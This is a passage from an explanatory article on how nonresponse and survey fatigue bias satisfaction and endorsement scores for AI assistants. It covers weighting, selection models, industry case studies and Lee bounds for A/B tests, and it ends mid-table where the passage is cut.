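| Three | 47% |

The dining survey alone did not measurably reduce the response rate in March, perhaps because it was short and on a subject students cared about. The groups that answered less had also received a long, intrusive questionnaire about alcohol and drugs. The decline levelled off, and no survey had a response rate below 44% in any group. Porter and colleagues suggest that a "hard-core" group will answer however often they are asked. They also think that fatigue wears off with time, since the reduction in response was smaller in March, after three autumn surveys, than in November, after two.

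A fall in response biases the score only if some kinds of people tire faster than others. The March response rate was 60% for both white and nonwhite students with no earlier surveys. With three earlier surveys, it was 55% for white students and 33% for nonwhite students. Each group had only about 50 nonwhite students, and the difference between the declines was only weakly significant, but a gap that large could greatly change who is in the results. Other evidence on fatigue is mixed. Porter and colleagues cite a study of US farm surveys that found no link between how often the government had contacted people and whether they responded.

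### Frequent users and limits on prompting

Frequent users of an assistant are most exposed to fatigue, because a survey that appears at random during use reaches them most often. Duan and colleagues give the formula. If a person is active on n days, and each day the company surveys a share r of active users, the person's chance of seeing the survey at least once is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a user has a 2% chance of being asked on each day they use the assistant, someone who uses it on 25 days a month has a 40% chance of being asked at least once that month, while someone who uses it on two days has a 4% chance.

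Users may ignore a survey because they are tired of being asked or because they are dissatisfied with the assistant. Someone who likes the assistant and has already answered four surveys may close the fifth without reading it. If daily users think better of the assistant than occasional ones, their fatigue will lower the score, whereas nonresponse from dissatisfied users raises it. To tell fatigue from dissatisfaction, a company could randomly assign users to receive different numbers of prompts, as Porter and colleagues did. If users who receive more prompts answer a smaller share of them, the extra prompts are the cause, because the assistant is the same for everyone.

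Asking too often can also make people dislike the product. In *Urgent*, a post on Apple's developer forum, an app maker reports negative reviews from users who complained that the rating prompt kept appearing. Users of an AI assistant might likewise give it a low score because they are tired of the survey.

Companies can reduce fatigue with a cool-off period, a minimum wait before they survey the same person again. LinkedIn waited at least 30 days between any two e-mail surveys and 90 days before repeating the same one. But Duan and colleagues point out that a cool-off period can create a new bias when the company draws a fresh random sample every day.

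Suppose half of the people active on a typical day use the assistant daily and half use it once a month, and that 80% of daily users and 60% of monthly users would endorse it. If the company surveys 2% of eligible active users each day, its first score is 70%. A daily user waits 50 days on average to be picked and then can't be surveyed again for 90 days, so in the long run 36% of daily users are eligible at any time. Monthly users are picked less often, so about 94% of them are eligible. Daily users then make up 27% of the eligible users active on a typical day, and the score falls to 65% without anyone changing their mind.

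LinkedIn addressed this by randomly dividing its members into more than 90 groups and surveying a different group each day. By the time a group is surveyed again, its cool-off period has passed. Each group is a random cross-section of members, so daily users don't disappear from the sample.

Google uses a similar method for its Happiness Tracking Surveys, which it began developing in 2006 and runs inside dozens of its products. *HaTS* (Müller and Sedley, 2014) explains that Google randomly assigns users to different weeks of the year and invites them only in their assigned week. Google selects people rather than page views, so someone who opens the product once that week is about as likely to be invited as someone who opens it fifty times. It waits at least 12 weeks before inviting the same person again, so it invites at most about 8% of users in any week.

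Google worded the invitation "Help us improve", followed by the product's name, to avoid attracting only people who want to complain or give praise. It also avoids pop-ups that block the page, because they interrupt and often annoy people. Müller and Sedley contrast this approach with always-open feedback forms, which tend to attract people who are having a problem at that moment.

Google often aims for about 400 or 1,000 responses, giving margins of error of roughly five and three percentage points. Those margins don't account for people who decline the invitation or never see it. Someone who uses the product one week in four has about a one-in-four chance of seeing an invitation when they are selected, and someone who has quit has no chance.

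## Weighting and modelling the missing answers

A company usually knows something about the users who ignore its survey, such as their country, their subscription plan and how often they use the assistant. Statisticians can use these records to estimate what those users would have said. Every method relies on an assumption about the users who didn't answer, and statisticians can't tell from the answers they have whether it is true.

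### Three kinds of missing answers

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) set out conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Statisticians now use three categories from this work, and *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* (stefvanbuuren.name) illustrates them with a weighing scale.

Data are missing completely at random when every measurement has the same chance of being lost, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. An endorsement survey would fit this description if a server fault deleted a random tenth of the replies. The fault would make the company's score less precise but would not bias it.

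A scale may also fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone has recorded the surface, and all objects on the same surface are equally likely to have a missing weight, the data are missing at random. The name is confusing because some values are more likely to be missing than others. In an endorsement survey, heavy users might answer more often than light users. The data are missing at random if endorsers and non-endorsers within each group are equally likely to reply.

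Data are missing not at random if the chance of a missing value depends on something unrecorded, such as the value itself. For example, a worn scale might fail more often with heavy objects. In a survey, two people might use the assistant equally often, on the same plan and in the same country, but the one who regrets using it might be more likely to close the survey without answering.

Weighting also requires everyone to have some chance of answering, a condition known as positivity. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, call this an idealization, because most surveys include a few "hardcore nonrespondents" who will effectively never reply. People who quit an assistant before a survey appears inside it have no chance of answering it, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

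### Post-stratification

Suppose a company invites 1,000 users to take a survey. It knows from its logs that 300 are heavy users and 700 are light users. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Invited | Chance of answering | Answers | Endorsements | Share endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 300 | 10% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Light users | 700 | 2% | 14 | 7 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 4.4% | 44 | 31 | 70% |

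The raw score is 70%. But heavy users gave 68% of the answers, although they are only 30% of the people invited. Post-stratification corrects this by calculating the score within each group, then averaging the groups according to their true sizes:

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

The method assumes that answers are missing at random within each group, so that the 14 light users who replied have the same views, on average, as the 686 who didn't.

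Post-stratification also makes the estimate less precise. Those 14 people's answers now carry 70% of the weight, so changing one of them would move the estimate by five points. The estimate's margin of sampling error is about 19 points, compared with 13 for the raw score.

If a company corrected for 20 countries, four plans and five levels of use at once, it would have 400 groups, many with no respondents. Pollsters often handle this with multilevel regression and post-stratification, which fits a single model to all the groups and pulls the estimates for groups with few answers towards the overall average. The estimates for the smallest groups then depend mostly on answers from people in other groups.

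### Inverse propensity weighting

The same correction can be made person by person. A heavy user has a one in ten chance of answering, so each heavy respondent counts as 10 people. A light user has a one in fifty chance, so each light respondent counts as 50. The 31 endorsements then represent 24 × 10 + 7 × 50 = 590 people out of 1,000, or 59%. In general,

estimate = (1/N) × sum over respondents of yᵢ / pᵢ

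In this inverse propensity weighting formula, N is the number of people invited, yᵢ is 1 if person i endorses their use of the assistant and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is that person's chance of answering.

*weightflow* (2026), which describes a software package for survey weighting, treats weighting by group as the special case in which pᵢ is the response rate of the person's group. A company can instead estimate pᵢ from dozens of traits, using anything from a simple regression to a neural network. A very flexible model may memorize who answered rather than capture the traits that predict answering, which produces extreme weights. To counter this, the package estimates each person's pᵢ with a model trained on other people.

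The estimated chances matter because each person ends up counting in proportion to their true chance divided by the estimated one. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) derive the resulting bias in *Recommendations as Treatments*, a paper on film and product recommendations. If a group of users has a 1% chance of answering and the company thinks it is 2%, the group counts for half its real size. (In a randomized test of two versions of an assistant, the company would have to estimate the chances separately for each version, because the version can affect who answers.)

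Very small chances of answering can make the weighted estimate unstable, even when those chances are correct. If someone with a one in 2,000 chance of answering does answer, their reply counts as 2,000 people. Analysts therefore often clip the weights, which means setting a maximum. If the company in the example capped its weights at 25 and divided by the total weight, its estimate would be 64%, about halfway between the raw score and the fully weighted one. Clipping makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the bias in place.

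Weights also can't represent people whom the data barely include. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), members of the film-rating site MovieLens guessed how they would rate films they hadn't seen, and some of them later rated those films. The researchers tried to weight the guesses that had a later rating to represent all 25,438 guesses. This brought most traits closer to the full set, but films with a later rating were still more popular than the full set by 0.46 standard deviations, down only slightly from 0.54 before weighting. Members almost never rated the obscure films, so there were almost no ratings of them to weight up.

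### Predicting the missing answers

Outcome regression predicts the missing answers from people's traits. The company uses its respondents' answers to model how endorsement depends on those traits, predicts an answer for each of the 1,000 people it invited, and averages the predictions. If the only trait is whether someone is a heavy or light user, the model predicts 80% endorsement for heavy users and 50% for light users, and the average is again 59%.

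With more traits, outcome regression and weighting can give different results. Outcome regression needs traits to relate to opinions in the same way for people who answered and people who didn't, and the model has to describe that relationship correctly. It can also hide gaps in the data. If no light users in Brazil reply, the model will still produce a figure for them, based on light users elsewhere and heavy users in Brazil.

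A company can combine the two methods. It takes the average prediction and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors among respondents:

estimate = mean(m) + (1/N) × sum over respondents of (yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ

Here mᵢ is the predicted chance that person i endorses their use. Suppose the prediction model is poor and gives 70% for everyone, but the estimated chances of answering are right. Among heavy users who answer, the model predicts 21 endorsements and the company receives 24. The three extra endorsements represent 30 people. Among light users who answer, the model predicts 9.8 and the company receives seven. The shortfall of 2.8 represents 140 people. The net correction is 30 − 140 = −110 people out of 1,000, which lowers the estimate from 70% to 59%.

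Suppose the predictions are right, at 80% and 50%, but the company wrongly assumes everyone has a 4.4% chance of answering. The prediction errors in each group add up to zero, so the estimate stays at 59%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the result is 70%, the same as the raw score.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it works if either model is right. When both are slightly wrong, its error depends on the product of the two errors. If the chances of answering are off by a tenth and the predictions by ten points, the estimate will be off by about one point. Dagdoug and Haziza explain that statistics offices find the method hard to use for people who ignore a whole survey, because the offices want one set of weights for every question and a prediction model is specific to one question. A company that cares mainly about a single endorsement question doesn't have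 this problem.

But the estimator is robust only to errors in the two models. It still requires the answers to be missing at random and everyone to have some chance of replying.

### Other rates that fit the same answers

In the example, all these methods assume that light users who endorse the assistant are as likely to answer as those who don't. Suppose instead that endorsers among the light users answer at 3% and the others at 1.5%. The seven endorsements then represent 7/0.03, or about 233 people, and the seven other answers represent 7/0.015, or about 467. That accounts for all 700 light users the company invited, only a third of whom endorse the assistant. If nothing changes for heavy users, the true rate is (240 + 233)/1,000, or 47%.

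If the two chances are swapped, 467 light users endorse the assistant and the true rate is 71%. The raw score of 70% is then about one point too low, and weighting increases the error by 11 points.

| Light endorsers' chance of answering | Other light users' chance | Answers from light users | True endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 7 yes, 7 no | 59% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 7 yes, 7 no | 47% |
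| 1.5% | 3% | 7 yes, 7 no | 71% |

The company receives the same 44 answers in all three cases, and a larger survey would not help it choose between them.

*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) notes that when data are missing not at random, the observed data cannot identify the quantities of interest without further assumptions. A company also cannot establish from its data that the answers are missing at random, because every pattern of observed data fits some missing-at-random model exactly, according to *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026).

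### Heckman's selection model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a method that allows willingness to answer to depend on the answer. For an endorsement survey, such a model gives each person two hidden scores, one for satisfaction and one for willingness to answer. Each score is the sum of a part that recorded traits explain and a part that they don't. People endorse their use of the assistant if their satisfaction is above some threshold, and answer the survey if their willingness is above another.

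The correlation between the two unexplained parts is usually written ρ. If ρ is zero, the answers are missing at random. If it is positive, people who like the assistant more than expected from their traits are also more likely to answer than expected, so the weighted score will be too high.

The answers alone aren't enough to estimate ρ. The standard model also assumes that the unexplained parts follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), and if they don't, the correction is wrong. The model is more reliable with an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects whether people answer but not what they think.

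A company can vary the response rate by sending reminders to a random half of the people it invites. Suppose 2% answer without a reminder and 70% of them endorse the assistant, while 4% answer with a reminder and 60% of them endorse it. If reminders don't change anyone's opinion, only 50% of the extra 2% endorse it. People who answer only after a reminder therefore seem less satisfied, and a model can extend that trend to those who didn't answer. But 96% of people didn't answer even with a reminder, so most of the estimate still depends on the assumed shape of that trend.

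*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris, 2026) uses a related model for questions with several ordered answers, such as satisfaction scales. The researchers applied it to about 3,000 respondents in the 2024 American National Election Study, in which roughly 65% of the people selected did not take part. Respondents had rated the interview on a seven-level scale. The researchers treated a poor rating as a sign of reluctance and assumed that people who refused were even more reluctant.

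People who were dissatisfied with their lives also tended to dislike the interview. The share choosing one of the top two answers about life satisfaction fell from 57% with the survey's ordinary weights to 35% after the correction, with an estimated ρ of 0.47. The correction changed the results on the national economy much less and hardly changed those on the death penalty. Ordinary weighting may therefore be adequate for some questions in a survey and badly wrong for others. A question about satisfaction with an AI assistant seems closer to the one about life satisfaction.

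Lafférs and colleagues present the life-satisfaction result as an illustration of how much nonresponse could matter, not as a firm new estimate. A gloomy person might rate both their life and the interview poorly without having been reluctant to take part, and the correction would then be too large. The method also depends more on the assumed curve when few people respond, so it would be less reliable for a pop-up that 2% of users answer.

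### Google's weighted recommender

The best-documented use of weighting for in-product satisfaction surveys comes from Google. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues studied a large recommendation system that asked users to rate an item they had recently consumed. Users answered about 2% of these surveys. Google trained a model on the ratings to predict satisfaction for everyone else, and used the predictions to help decide what to recommend.

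The researchers found that the response rate rose with satisfaction. Because an unanswered survey has no score, they had to compare slices of the data, and the slices with higher scores had higher response rates. A model trained only on the ratings would therefore learn mostly from satisfied people.

They replaced it with a neural network that had two outputs, or heads, both using the same descriptions of the user, the item and the context, such as the device and the time of day. They trained one head on every survey shown, answered or not, to predict whether the user would respond. They trained the other on the answered surveys to predict satisfaction, weighting each rating by one divided by the first head's predicted chance of a response.

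Because 98% of surveys went unanswered, the response head had few answered ones to learn from. The researchers discarded most of the unanswered surveys so that the head trained on equal numbers of answered and unanswered ones, then rescaled its predictions to match the real response rate. This made the head learn faster and predict more accurately than when it was trained on the full data.

Christakopoulou and colleagues also clipped the weights at values corresponding to the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rate. The quarter of cases with the lowest predicted response rates therefore all got the same weight. They accept that this leaves some bias in exchange for less noise.

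In tests on recorded data, the weighted model predicted ratings more accurately than the old one where the estimated chance of responding was low, and did no worse where it was high. But the researchers could measure errors only on surveys that people had answered. They could therefore show that the model had improved for people who were unlikely to reply but did, but not whether people who never replied felt the same way.

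The researchers then compared the two models in live use. They sorted users into random buckets and ranked the buckets by response rate, which was under 0.84% in the lowest group and between 2.6% and 4.8% in the highest. With the weighted model, unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall. It fell most in the buckets with the lowest response rates and rose slightly in those with the highest. This is what one would expect if the old model had neglected people who seldom answer, though random buckets may differ in response rate partly by chance. The paper doesn't define unsatisfying engagement, and if the measure comes from survey answers, it also leaves out people who never respond.

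The paper describes its data as missing not at random, because hidden factors influence both whether people respond and how they rate an item. But the weights depend only on recorded features. They can correct for differences between users with long and short histories, for example, but not for annoyed users being less likely to answer than contented users with the same record.

Weighting is still used for such surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking viewers how well a video matched their interests and weighting the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse bias. Meta writes that the resulting data "accurately reflects real user preferences", which is true only if the weights account for everything that links people's preferences to their willingness to answer.

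### TikTok's survey-submission model

TikTok built a similar system to show users fewer videos they disliked or found inappropriate. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate "survey-submit" model that predicts whether a user will answer a survey. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before. When TikTok trained the model that predicts what users answer, it weighted each answer by one divided by the predicted chance that the user would respond.

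The researchers measured how well each model could tell videos that people said they disliked from other videos, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Weighting raised the score from 0.742 to 0.766 overall, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to answer. As at Google, these were reluctant users who had answered. The weighted model's average predictions could still be far off. For reports of sexual content in the same quarter of users, they were 46% too low, compared with 74% without weighting.

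In live tests, the share of survey respondents reporting sexual content fell by 1.44%, and the share calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%. Yu and colleagues also calculated a corrected rate:

corrected rate = (sum of 1/p over people reporting the problem) / (sum of 1/p over everyone who answered)

For sexual content this corrected rate fell by 3.9%. The researchers took the larger fall as validation of their method. But p came from the same survey-submit model as the training weights. If that model's predictions of who answers are wrong, the error will affect both the recommender and the measure of its success.

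Better evidence comes from outside the surveys. After TikTok launched the full system, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These figures are incomplete too, because users choose whether to report or dislike a video, but they don't depend on who answers a survey.

### Cisco's simulated chatbot ratings

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (May 2026), Cisco researchers Morandi and Viswanathan wanted to use the few chatbot replies that get a thumbs up or thumbs down to estimate the share of all replies that users would find satisfactory. Unlike the Google team, they assumed that dissatisfied users rate more often.

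For a given topic, let q be the share of good replies, r₁ the chance that a user rates a good reply and r₀ the chance that a user rates a bad one. A company can observe two things:

share of replies with a rating = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

share of ratings that are positive = q × r₁ / [q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀]

These are two equations in three unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit. The light users' 14 answers in the earlier example, for instance, fitted endorsement rates of 33%, 50% and 67%.

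To test possible solutions, the researchers needed data in which they knew the truth, so they took 20,000 chatbot replies that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had scored from 1 to 10. They counted the 62.5% of replies that scored 7 or more as good. A clustering program sorted about half of the prompts into 18 topics, and the researchers left out the rest, which it couldn't place.

They then simulated the users. In each topic, a good reply had a 2% to 12% chance of getting a rating. For a bad reply, they multiplied that chance by a random factor between 1 and a maximum, which was 10 in the main test. The simulated users always rated honestly.

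In the main test, 26% of the ratings were positive, 36 points below the true rate. Inverse propensity weighting by topic gave 38%, an error of 25 points. A more elaborate statistical model, which also assumed that good and bad replies within a topic were equally likely to be rated, was off by 26 points. Weighting by topic corrects for some topics getting more ratings than others, but not for bad replies getting more ratings within a topic.

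The researchers also built a model with informative priors, which are starting beliefs that the data can modify. They told it that r₁ was probably near 7% and that bad replies were probably about 2.5 times as likely to get a rating as good ones. Its estimate was 55%, an error of 8 points. They repeated the comparison with other maximum factors:

| Maximum factor | Error of raw score | Error of weighting by topic | Error with informed priors |
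|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 0.2 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 36 points | 25 points | 8 points |
| 30 | 43 points | 31 points | 13 points |

The informed model's errors stay between 4 and 13 points throughout. But when good and bad replies are equally likely to get a rating, the model does worse than the raw score because it corrects for a bias that isn't there.

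The priors account for the improvement. A model with the same structure but only vague priors was off by 33 points in the main test. The informative priors also suited the simulation, since 7% is the average of the 2% to 12% range from which the researchers drew r₁. A company working with real users wouldn't know that average.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their priors concern only how people use the rating buttons, and that they put no informative prior on the quality of the replies. But once a company has counted its ratings, a belief about the buttons implies a belief about quality. The two equations give

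q / (1 − q) = (r₀ / r₁) × (thumbs up / thumbs down)

The paper gives the example of a company that gets a thumbs up on 5% of replies and a thumbs down on 10%. The share of good replies then depends on the assumed ratio:

| How many times as likely a bad reply is to get a rating | Implied share of good replies |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 56% |
| 6 | 75% |

The researchers suggest choosing the prior by assuming that about half of all replies are good. Here that gives a ratio of 2, which in turn implies that half the replies are good. They say this is not circular because the priors are wide enough to allow for other levels of quality, and they advise companies to check how much the result changes when the priors change. But the first estimate largely repeats the starting assumption. Later changes in the ratings could still show whether the chatbot was improving,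 if people's rating habits stayed the same. If satisfied users were more likely to leave ratings, as in Google's data, the correction would shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

The informed model's 95% intervals were a fair measure of its uncertainty and included the true value in all 50 repetitions of the main test. But they were typically about 40 points wide, so a company could not use them to tell a mediocre chatbot from a good one.

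The paper's introduction mentions a real deployment in which the raw ratings suggested 34% quality, and it gives the true figure as 83%. The example comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). Morandi and Viswanathan call the 83% a "recovered" figure, which suggests that it was also an estimate. The example is therefore weak evidence that such large gaps occur in practice. The paper's own tests use only simulated bias.

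### Checking a correction

Analysts often choose between models by hiding some of the data and seeing which model predicts it best. Morandi and Viswanathan show why this can fail when some replies are unrated. On a standard measure of this kind, their informed model scored −133.6 and a model that assumed every reply within a topic was equally likely to be rated scored −134.7, a negligible difference. Yet one model's estimate of the true quality was off by 8 points and the other's by 26. Both models reproduced the number of ratings and the share that were positive, and their estimates differed only for the replies that nobody had rated.

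The three versions of the light-user example would also score the same on such a test, since each predicts 14 answers, seven of them positive. Accurately predicting who will respond doesn't show which version is right either, because a model could correctly predict that 2% of light users will answer and we still wouldn't know whether endorsers answer twice as often as the rest.

Schnabel and colleagues used a better test on the Yahoo music ratings that Marlin and colleagues had collected. They trained their models on the songs that listeners had chosen to rate and tested them on the songs picked at random. With weighting, the average squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99. To estimate how the chance of a rating depended on the rating itself, they had set aside 5% of the random ratings. The rule they used was

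chance of answering, given answer r = (share of respondents giving answer r) × (response rate) / (share of everyone who would give answer r)

A company could apply this rule to its survey if it followed up a random sample of light users and persuaded nearly all of them to answer. Suppose a third of that sample endorsed the assistant. In the original survey, 2% of light users responded, and half of those endorsed it. Endorsers therefore had a 3% chance of answering (0.5 × 0.02 / 0.333), and the others had a 1.5% chance (0.5 × 0.02 / 0.667). The follow-up would put the true endorsement rate at 47%, not 59%. A sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about seven points, small enough to distinguish a third from a half.

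## Randomized experiments and intention-to-treat analysis

A company choosing between two versions of its assistant can give each version to a random half of its users and compare the results. Such tests work well for outcomes such as clicks, which the company can record for every user. They are less reliable for endorsement, because users can stop using the assistant or ignore the survey after the test has started.

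### Comparing everyone who started

Intention-to-treat analysis groups people by the version they got at random, whether or not they kept using it. The alternative is to compare only the people who are still using each version, or only those who answer a survey about it. The two approaches can give opposite results, as in this invented example:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
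| Still using it after a month | 800 | 600 |
| Days of use per week, among those still using it | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Days of use per week, among everyone assigned | 2.4 | 2.1 |

Among continuing users, the new version looks better. But it lost 200 more people, and across everyone assigned, it reduced use.

The company can calculate the last row because its logs contain a figure for everyone. Zero days of use is the correct figure for someone who quit, whereas someone who ignored a survey still has an opinion that the company doesn't know. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, make the same distinction between engagement, which a company can observe for all users in a test, and sentiment, which it learns only from those who respond. An intention-to-treat analysis of endorsement would need an answer from every person assigned to each version, including those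 who left.

Economists face a similar problem with wages. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) studied Job Corps, a US program that gives disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24 education and job training. In the mid-1990s, researchers randomly chose which eligible applicants could enroll. Some people who were allowed to enroll never did, but the analysis kept them in the program group. Total earnings were easy to compare, since someone without a job earned nothing. But Lee wanted to know whether the program raised the hourly wage people could earn, and someone without a job has no wage to record.

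### What random assignment guarantees

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences. In the Job Corps study, the program and control groups had similar backgrounds, education, income and work histories when the experiment began.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the people whose outcomes researchers can observe later will be alike in both groups. In one job-training experiment, about 61% of the program group had a recorded wage after four years, compared with 57% of the control group. If the extra workers could get only low-paid jobs, they would pull down the program group's average wage, even if the training had raised what everyone could earn.

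A test comparing two assistants has the same problem. If impatient people give up on the new version because it is slow, the difference in scores will again reflect both a change in opinions and a change in who answers.

### Google's simulation of a false gain

Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, who worked at Google, simulated a test that split 10,000 users at random between an old and a new version, and repeated it 5,000 times. Satisfaction was the same under both versions, so the whole difference in the survey results came from who answered.

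Two user traits affected both satisfaction and willingness to answer. One made people more satisfied and, if they had the new version, more likely to answer. The other made people less satisfied and less likely to answer under either version. As a result, about 15% of users answered under the new version and 9% under the old one. Among respondents, satisfaction was 7 percentage points higher with the new version, although the true difference was zero.

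The researchers then tried to remove the false gain. Because assignment was random, they could estimate satisfaction separately for each version, treating nonrespondents as missing data, and subtract one estimate from the other. They tested inverse propensity weighting, outcome regression, a doubly robust combination of the two, and adversarial balancing, which adjusts the weights until a classifier can barely distinguish the weighted respondents from the full group.

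The methods used the true values of both traits in one set of tests and only distorted versions in another, much as a company might know a user's message count but not their patience. The table gives errors in percentage points. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average error, while the typical error is the median size of the error across tests.

| Method | Average error, true traits | Typical error, true traits | Average error, distorted traits | Typical error, distorted traits |
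|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Outcome regression | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Doubly robust | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With the true traits, outcome regression was almost exactly right on average across 5,000 tests. But a company runs a test only once, and a single estimate was typically off by 6 points, nearly as much as with no correction. With distorted traits, outcome regression and the doubly robust method typically had larger errors than no correction. Adversarial balancing had the smallest typical error in both cases, though its estimates still averaged a gain of about 3 points when there was none.

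Inverse propensity weighting removed little of the false gain, even when the weights used the true traits. This is surprising because the simulated answers were missing at random among users with the same traits. Real answers may not be, so a company would probably get worse results.

Yildiz and colleagues had more success estimating a narrower effect, that of the new version on the people who received it and answered the survey. The company already has those people's opinions of the new version, so it only has to estimate what they would have said about the old one. With the true traits, the best method was entropy balancing, which weights the old version's respondents until their average traits match those of the new version's respondents. Its typical error was 1.8 points with the true traits and 2.3 with distorted ones. A simple regression that controlled for the traits did almost as well,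 with typical errors of 1.9 and 2.8 points.

The narrower question excludes anyone who stopped answering because of the new version. If a change drives away a tenth of users and pleases the rest, this estimate will show only that the rest are pleased.

### Always-responders

To compare the same kind of people under both versions, it helps to sort users by what they would do in each case. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin set out this approach, called principal stratification, in 2002. For a survey about two versions of an assistant, there are four types of user:

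| Type | With the old version | With the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Always-responders | Answer | Answer |
| Old-version-only responders | Answer | Don't answer |
| New-version-only responders | Don't answer | Answer |
| Never-responders | Don't answer | Don't answer |

A person's type doesn't depend on which version they get, so random assignment should put about the same number of each type in both groups. Each version's respondents are a mixture of always-responders and people who would respond only if they got that version. A fair comparison would use the always-responders alone, since only they would give an opinion whichever version they got. But the company can't pick them out, because it sees each person with only one version.

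### Lee's bounds

Lee's method bounds the size of the effect on always-responders. It assumes monotonicity, which means that changing the version can shift people's willingness to answer in only one direction. If the new version gets more answers, everyone who would have answered with the old version would also answer with the new one, so there are no old-version-only responders.

Suppose a company assigns 1,000 people to the old version of its assistant and 1,000 to the new one. With the new version, 150 people answer the survey and 105 of them (70%) endorse it. With the old version, 90 people answer and 54 of them (60%) endorse it. The new version appears to be 10 points better.

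Under monotonicity, all 90 of the old version's respondents are always-responders. Random assignment means that the new version's group should also contain about 90 always-responders. The other 60 people who answered did so only because they had the new version. They make up 40% of its respondents:

share to remove = (15% − 9%) / 15% = 40%

The company doesn't know which 60 people to remove, so it works out the two extreme cases. In one, all 60 endorsed the new version. In the other, they are all 45 people who didn't endorse it and 15 who did.

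| Answers removed from the new version's group | Answers left | Endorsements left | Share endorsing | Difference from old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 105 | 70% | +10 points |
| 60 endorsements | 90 | 45 | 50% | −10 points |
| 45 other answers and 15 endorsements | 90 | 90 | 100% | +40 points |

The effect on always-responders could be anywhere from −10 to +40 points. The company therefore can't tell from the survey whether the new version is better or worse, even for the people most willing to answer. A larger test with the same percentages would give the same range, and sampling error would widen the range in a small test.

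If fewer people answer with the new version, the company removes answers from the old version's group instead. In the earlier example of a worse version whose critics stopped answering, version A received 240 endorsements in 400 answers and version B received 200 in 250, a gain of 20 percentage points. If everyone who answered under B would also have answered under A, the company should remove 150 of A's answers. Depending on which answers are removed, A's endorsement rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. Switching to B could therefore have changed opinions by anything from −16 to +44 points, which should make the company less confident in the 20-point gain.

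### When the bounds are narrow

The range narrows as the two response rates get closer. If 100 people had answered with the new version instead of 150, and 70% of them had endorsed it, the company would remove only 10 answers. The range would be +7 to +18 points, so the new version would be better for always-responders throughout the range, before allowing for sampling error.

Lee's bounds can be narrow even when most outcomes are missing, as long as the missing share is similar in both groups. Ninety weeks into the Job Corps experiment, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but the share was almost the same in both groups, and Lee put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, 61% of one group and 57% of the other had a recorded wage, and the range was about −2% to +9%. Filling in every missing wage with a very high or very low value instead gave a range of −75% to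 +80%.

Surveys inside a product are a harder case because few people answer, so a small difference in response rates can be proportionally large. If 0.6% of people answer with one version and 0.5% with the other, the gap is only a tenth of a percentage point, but the company must remove a sixth of the answers from the group with the higher response rate.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment on a social media platform in which the tested change affected how likely users were to leave. The Lee bounds on the effects were still tight. These were effects on users' behaviour, which the platform recorded for everyone who logged in, so survey nonresponse was not an additional problem.

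A company can sometimes narrow the range by using data collected about people before the test. Suppose that 150 people answered with the new version: 90 heavy users, 81 of whom endorsed it, and 60 light users, 24 of whom endorsed it. Suppose the 90 people who answered with the old version were 54 heavy users and 36 light users. The company would then have to remove 36 heavy users and 24 light users from the new version's group. Endorsement among those who remain can no longer reach 100%, because 36 light users didn't endorse the new version and the company can remove only 24 of them. The top of the range falls from +40 to +27 points, while the bottom stays at −10.

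Even if the bounds are narrow, they apply only to always-responders, who make up 9% of the people assigned in the main example. The effect could be different for everyone else, including people who quit before the survey appeared.

### When monotonicity fails

Some product changes probably affect answering in only one direction. If the old version often crashed before the survey appeared, fixing the crash should let more people answer and is unlikely to stop anyone from answering.

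Monotonicity is more doubtful for changes to an assistant's personality, because it fails if a change makes some people answer and others stop. A warmer tone might encourage some users to stay and fill in surveys but irritate others enough to make them leave. A more cautious assistant might reassure some people and frustrate others. Lee gives a similar example from Job Corps, where help with finding a job could put some people into work while career counseling could persuade others to give up work to study.

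The failure can be serious even when both versions have the same response rate. Suppose 90 people answer in each group, and 60 of them are always-responders, half of whom endorse whichever version they get. With the old version, the other 30 respondents are critics. With the new version, such critics don't answer, but 30 enthusiasts do.

| | Always-responders who endorse | Other endorsers | Answers | Share endorsing |
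|---|---|---|---|---|
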